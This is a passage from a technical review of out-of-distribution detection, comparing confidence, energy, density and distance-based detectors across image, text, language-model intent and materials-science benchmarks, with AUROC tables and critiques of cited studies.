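DINOv2 ViT-G/14 was the best network on both test sets. It beat ResNet-50 by more on the unseen classes of ImageNet-OOD than on Textures, so the gap between the two sets shrank from 25 points to 12 with the best score. But the network still accepted 45% of the unseen-class pictures. The real gap is probably wider, because Textures contains many known-class pictures.

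With this network, feature overlap left even a supervised probe more than 5 AUROC points short of a perfect score, and the overlap shrank very slowly as models grew. Using the unfamiliar pictures to choose the best feature directions would again have removed much of the other error, so large networks still contain useful information that current scores miss.

Making a model larger and more accurate is not enough to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 and Swin-T were about 5 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but no better at detection overall. Many detection scores may suit transformers poorly because they were developed on convolutional networks.

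The content of the training data also matters. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, networks with similar accuracy differed widely in AUROC. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did far better than others, but they had already been trained on the supposedly new classes, because ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well MSP detects a class that is also missing from the pretraining data.

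Zhang and colleagues also used MSP and max-logit to compare CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary classifier of the same size. Without further training, CLIP was clearly better than the classifier on far images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its results on near images were mixed. DINOv2 with a newly trained last layer was better than the classifier in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones. Broad pretraining can therefore help with near classes and changes of appearance, even without a new score. But the closest classes remain hard for large pretrained networks, as the 2026 results for EVA02-L and CLIP-based detectors show.

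### Modelling the pictures directly

All these methods start from a network that learned to tell classes apart or to produce general features. A *density model* instead learns how likely each picture is, written p(x), and flags the unlikely ones. This seems closer to testing whether a picture is familiar.

Li, Lu and colleagues object that detection depends on how likely a picture is among familiar pictures *compared with* unfamiliar ones, and p(x) gives only its likelihood among familiar ones. Their example uses single numbers instead of pictures. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible density model ranks values by their distance from 0, so it wrongly treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model that places the familiar mean far to the left of 0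 describes the familiar data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as more suspicious and reaches 92.1%, the highest AUROC possible.

A density model can also be accurate about differences that don't matter. Suppose half of the familiar pictures show dogs from 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats from 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model would assign a much lower likelihood to a typical dog picture than to a typical cat picture, although both are familiar.

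The same conflict appears in real networks. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a simpler one. As they did, the Gaussians described familiar pictures steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. They also tested a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Trained on ImageNet, it did fairly well against iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, many of which it reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on them.

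Density models that work on raw images tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels more than what the image shows. This makes them better suited to detecting changes in appearance than to recognising a new class that looks much like the old ones. Viviers and colleagues designed CovariateFlow for the first of these tasks.

A detector from May 2026 has the same weakness. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use a single diffusion model trained on photographs of faces to detect unfamiliar pictures of any kind. They add increasing amounts of noise to a picture and ask the model to predict the noise at each step t. From the predictions εₜ they compute two numbers:

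path energy = Σₜ ‖εₜ‖²

dynamics energy = Σₜ ‖εₜ₊₁ − εₜ‖²

The first number measures the total size of the predictions, and the second measures how abruptly they change. The detector flags a picture if its two numbers are far from those of about 100 familiar pictures. It needs no further training and averaged an AUROC of 93.7% over 12 pairs of datasets, but in most pairs the two datasets were very different. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it reached 95.1% against house numbers but only 54.7% against CIFAR-100.

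Li, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when the new classes resemble the known ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 77.4% for the same pair of datasets without explaining the difference. Even that figure is about 10 points below the near-distribution average for MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

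## Does the same pattern appear in language and other fields?

Confidence-based scores struggle with closely related new classes in text much as they do in images. For a classifier of news headlines, MSP detected headlines from other categories with an AUROC of 74%, and reviews with an AUROC of 84% to 97%. A change of style often lowers confidence less in text than in images, because text classifiers tend to keep giving the right answer. There is less evidence outside classification, and much of it concerns other kinds of score.

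### New topics and new styles

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help predict its label, and background features, which don't. If the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "film" is a background feature. A new label or topic is a semantic shift, and a new style or source, such as book reviews, is a *background shift*, the text version of covariate shift.

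An ideal classifier ignores the background. If the semantic features s and the background features b are independent, and b doesn't depend on the label y, then

p(y | s, b) ∝ p(s | y) × p(b) × p(y)

The term p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose "beautifully" is eight times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the two labels are equally common. The probability of "positive" is then 8/9, or about 0.89, whether the review is about a film or a book. A density model trained on film reviews would give the book review a much lower probability than the film review, because "book" is rare in film reviews.

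Arora, Huang and He therefore expected confidence to detect semantic shift better and density to detect background shift better. They tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets. They computed MSP with RoBERTa, a pretrained network they fine-tuned as a classifier. For the density score, they used the *perplexity* of GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on the same familiar text. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next.

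The table shows AUROC for some of the pairs. Each example in MNLI and SNLI has two sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last column shows by how many points the classifier's accuracy changed on the new source.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | MSP | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 78.9% | 60.2% | New labels |
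| Four kinds of Wikipedia article | Ten other kinds | 88.8% | 75.4% | New labels |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film review sentences (SST-2) | 85.9% | 98.9% | −9.3 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1% | 75.7% | −4.4 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6% | 96.7% | −12.2 |

MSP was better than perplexity on both pairs with new labels, and perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new source. Two pairs are not much evidence that MSP is better when the labels are new.

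Changes in accuracy explain much of the variation in MSP's AUROC. In the five source pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, MSP had an AUROC between 76% and 86%. In the other seven, where accuracy fell by 5 points or less or rose, it was between 45% and 67%. So MSP detected a new source mainly when the classifier had become less reliable, as a failure detector should. On ImageNet-R, where ResNet-50 misclassifies most of the renditions, confidence drops much more.

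Both scores did badly on most of the *challenge data*, texts written or altered to expose a classifier's weaknesses. MSP had an AUROC between 52% and 76% on all eight sets. Perplexity reached 98.3% on one set built from templates but only 19.6% on another, in which "and true is true" appears five times at the end of the first sentence. Repetition makes the later words easy to predict, so GPT-2 gave the altered text a higher probability than ordinary text. But the added phrase doesn't change the correct label, so accepting these examples is a mistake only if the classifier gets them wrong or the aim is to flag every shift.

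### Near, far and distinct text

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran et al. (2023) compared eight detectors borrowed from image research. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on headlines from seven news categories and grouped unfamiliar text as near, far or "distinct" by how similar a person would find it to those headlines. The table shows AUROC for three of the detectors.

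| Unfamiliar text | Group | Average length in words | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from other categories | Near | 10 | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Tweets | Near | 30 | 74.8% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | Far | 10 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Far | 133 | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | Far | 231 | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
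| Text in other languages | Distinct | 19 | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Length accounts for some of the gap between near and far texts, since the familiar headlines average 10 words and most of the far texts are much longer. The fairest comparison is between the other headlines and the film review sentences, which are equally short. The gap between those two was 10 points for MSP, 15 for energy and 16 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

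The tweets are a doubtful test of new-class detection because they cover similar topics to the news headlines but are written very differently. Replacing MSP with energy raised AUROC by 10.0 points on the tweets and by only 3.4 on the other headlines. As with images, a score can look better because it is more sensitive to style.

Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a known category. MSP barely separated these from real headlines, with an AUROC of 59.0%, and the nearest-neighbour detector reached only 67.6%. The network evidently relied on which words were present and much less on their order. This fits the view that a detector accepts an input that contains familiar features, even if their combination is meaningless.

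A second experiment tested new topics and new sources separately. MSP had AUROCs of 90% to 96% when the unfamiliar text came from a different group of newsgroups, such as sports instead of computers, and 76% to 92% when reviews came from a different source. Energy scored 1 to 5 points higher than MSP on all six topic pairs and very slightly lower on all six source pairs.

The source pairs can't show much about energy, though, because those classifiers have only two labels, positive and negative. Training with softmax pushes two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so they end up close to z and −z. Then

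MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|z|)) and energy = log(exp(z) + exp(−z))

Both rise with |z| and depend on nothing else, so they rank every text in the same order.

Arora, Huang and He tested the same six source pairs in 2021 with the same size of RoBERTa. MSP averaged 70% in their study and 82% in the one by Baran and colleagues, a gap larger than most of the differences between detectors. One reason may be that Arora, Huang and He trained for three passes through the data, while Baran and colleagues trained for up to 100 and stopped when results no longer improved.

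### Same labels, different sentences

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes a language test that seems to show almost total failure. The classifier is BART, a pretrained language network, fine-tuned on MNLI. The table shows FPR95.

| Unfamiliar text | MSP | Max-logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

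Li, Lu and colleagues write that the QNLI figures are above 92%, but their own results, shown here, are lower.

A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores did not separate SNLI from MNLI at all. Whether they should is debatable. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI but a different source, image captions. If the goal is to flag only new classes, accepting SNLI is correct. If the goal is to flag the classifier's errors, a perfect detector would flag about a fifth of SNLI, because the RoBERTa classifier that Arora, Huang and He trained on MNLI labelled 80.4% of it correctly. The accepted SNLI pairs all count as errors only if the goal is to flag every change of source.

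QNLI is better evidence of a failure. It pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. MNLI's labels don't describe that relationship, yet the detectors accepted more than four-fifths of the pairs. The test is also unusual because it changes the task. Arora, Huang and He leave such changes out of their study, since users normally know what a system is for.

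### Unseen requests to a language model

A company might want a large language model to answer a fixed set of customer requests and pass everything else on. Here a new class is a new *intent*, something the customer wants that the service doesn't cover. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, warned that earlier tests had neglected requests from the right domain but outside the supported list. They built two datasets of such requests and found that pretrained networks handled them poorly, especially when the intents were closely related and there were few training examples.

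*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, without any further training. The hardest test used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, with 38 intents treated as familiar and 39 as unseen. MSP had an AUROC of 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. In two tests built from another collection's banking and travel requests, it reached 89.0% and 91.2%. The energy score's AUROC on Banking77 was 41.8%, but this may be a copying error, because the paper gives identical figures for a cosine-distance detector.

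The poor result on Banking77 is unsurprising, because the model had never learned which 38 intents the service covered. Its softmax output gives a probability for each possible next word rather than for each intent, whereas an image classifier has an output for each known class. The good results on the other collection must therefore come from a difference in the text, perhaps in how predictable the next word is.

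It isn't clear whether the model's hidden layers contain the missing information. A supervised probe on one layer reached 95.8% on the Banking77 intents in the main comparison but 45% in a later analysis of the same split.

That later analysis also includes 500 paraphrases of familiar requests, written by another language model. The paraphrases keep the customer's intent, so the service should answer them. The table shows how three distance-based detectors classified them at a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary requests.

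| Detector | Unseen intents, AUROC | Unseen intents flagged | Paraphrases, AUROC | Paraphrases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 70% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Principal components | 62% | 12% | 98% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 9% | 95% | 73% |

All three detectors flagged most of the reworded requests and let through most of the new ones, as image detectors do with drawings and new species. The effect may be smaller with real customers, because paraphrases from a single model are likely to share a style, which would make them easier to recognise as a group.

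### Comparing two language models

A more promising way to use token probabilities is to compare two models. One is the original language model, and the other is a copy fine-tuned on familiar text. The score for a text x is

log p_tuned(x) − log p_original(x)

Common phrases are likely under both models, so their contributions largely cancel, leaving a measure of how much more typical the text is of the familiar domain than of text in general. This partly answers the objection that a density model has nothing to compare its probabilities with.

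In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used this score as a baseline with two sizes of Gemma 2. AUROC was above 99% when the familiar text was newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar text came from four other collections. It fell to between 73% and 82% when the familiar text was one of four categories of news article and the unfamiliar text was the other three. But unseen intents were easy to detect when they were plainly different, with an AUROC of 97% to 98% when the familiar requests were about music, books and films and the unfamiliar ones were for weather forecasts and restaurant bookings.

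The paper's own detector learns which internal features in one layer tend to occur with which features in the next. It reached AUROCs of 81% to 98% on the news categories, better than the method that compares two models, but did worse than that method on the four collections far from the training distribution.

Some of the news articles counted as the detector's mistakes arguably belonged to the familiar category. When that category was business, the science and technology articles it accepted most readily included reports of Intel's profits and of losses at the computer maker Gateway. When the familiar category was science and technology, it accepted a business article about Microsoft's messaging software. Shaheen and Mendelson chose these cases to illustrate the overlap, so the cases don't show how common it is. But news categories clearly have the same problem as image test sets that contain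 known classes.

### Confidence in generated text

A language model that writes a summary or an answer assigns a probability to each word it produces. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities can reveal unfamiliar inputs, using a model that summarised BBC news articles. The perplexity of its summaries, which is calculated from these probabilities, had an AUROC of 82.6% against Reddit posts and 77.9% against chat conversations, but only 52.9% and 41.7% against two collections of articles from other news publishers.

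An earlier study that they cite suggests a reason. A summariser trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. A stock phrase like this is easy to predict, so the model can assign high confidence to a useless summary.

Entropy, which considers the alternatives to each word as well as the word chosen, did better, with 76.9% and 59.8% on the other news collections. Hofmann and colleagues' proposed method reached 94.4% and 93.5% using the model's internal representations of its output, so these representations contained information missing from the word probabilities.

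A detector for text also has to combine the features of many words, whereas one for images can use a single feature vector per image. Averaging the word features can erase the evidence that a text is unfamiliar. In one example, every familiar text has two words, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two words, with features near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), even though no word in one resembles a word in the other. One method instead learns which words to give more weight.

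Word probabilities are more useful for catching wrong answers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The log-probability of a model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 68.1% on the difficult exam questions in MMLU-Pro and 78.2% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A separately trained predictor scored 66.2% and 54.6%. These figures measure failure detection and don't show whether the models were trained on similar questions.

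### Materials without classes

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) looked for the same kind of failure in materials science. The researchers used *graph neural networks*, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links, to predict a physical property of the crystal, such as its refractive index. The output is a single number, so there are no class logits and no softmax. They therefore tested 15 detectors that use the network's features, and their results are not direct evidence about confidence-based scores.

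Researchers divided materials by chemical composition or crystal structure, for example into oxides and everything else. They treated the larger group as familiar and the smaller one as unfamiliar. Five properties, four types of network and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable combinations. Every detector's median AUROC was within one point of 50%. The best detector, based on cosine similarity to the training materials, averaged 53.1%.

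The table compares the detectors with a supervised probe.

| Predicted property | Supervised probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Shear modulus | 60.0% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Formation energy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Vibration frequency | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

For the first two properties, the features contained some information that the detectors missed, though the probe beat the cosine detector by only 3 or 4 points. For the other three, even the probe found none. The difference was often clear from the chemical formulas, so the networks must have discarded it or stored it in a form the probe couldn't use. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression, may need only coarse information such as density and average bond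 stiffness.

One plausible reason the detectors did so much worse here than on images is that the task has no classes. Training a network to predict a single number doesn't push it to form the class clusters that distance-based detectors measure from. But the test also differs from image benchmarks in its data, its networks and the kind of shift, so it can't show how much the missing classes matter.

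The detectors worked better when the network's predictions were less accurate. In 153 of the 264 combinations, the prediction error was larger on the unfamiliar materials than on the familiar ones. Among these, the cosine detector's AUROC was about 18 points higher for each doubling of the error, although the size of the error explained less than half of the variation. In the other 111 combinations, the network predicted the supposedly unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones, so a researcher who only wanted to avoid bad predictions would have had little reason to flag them.
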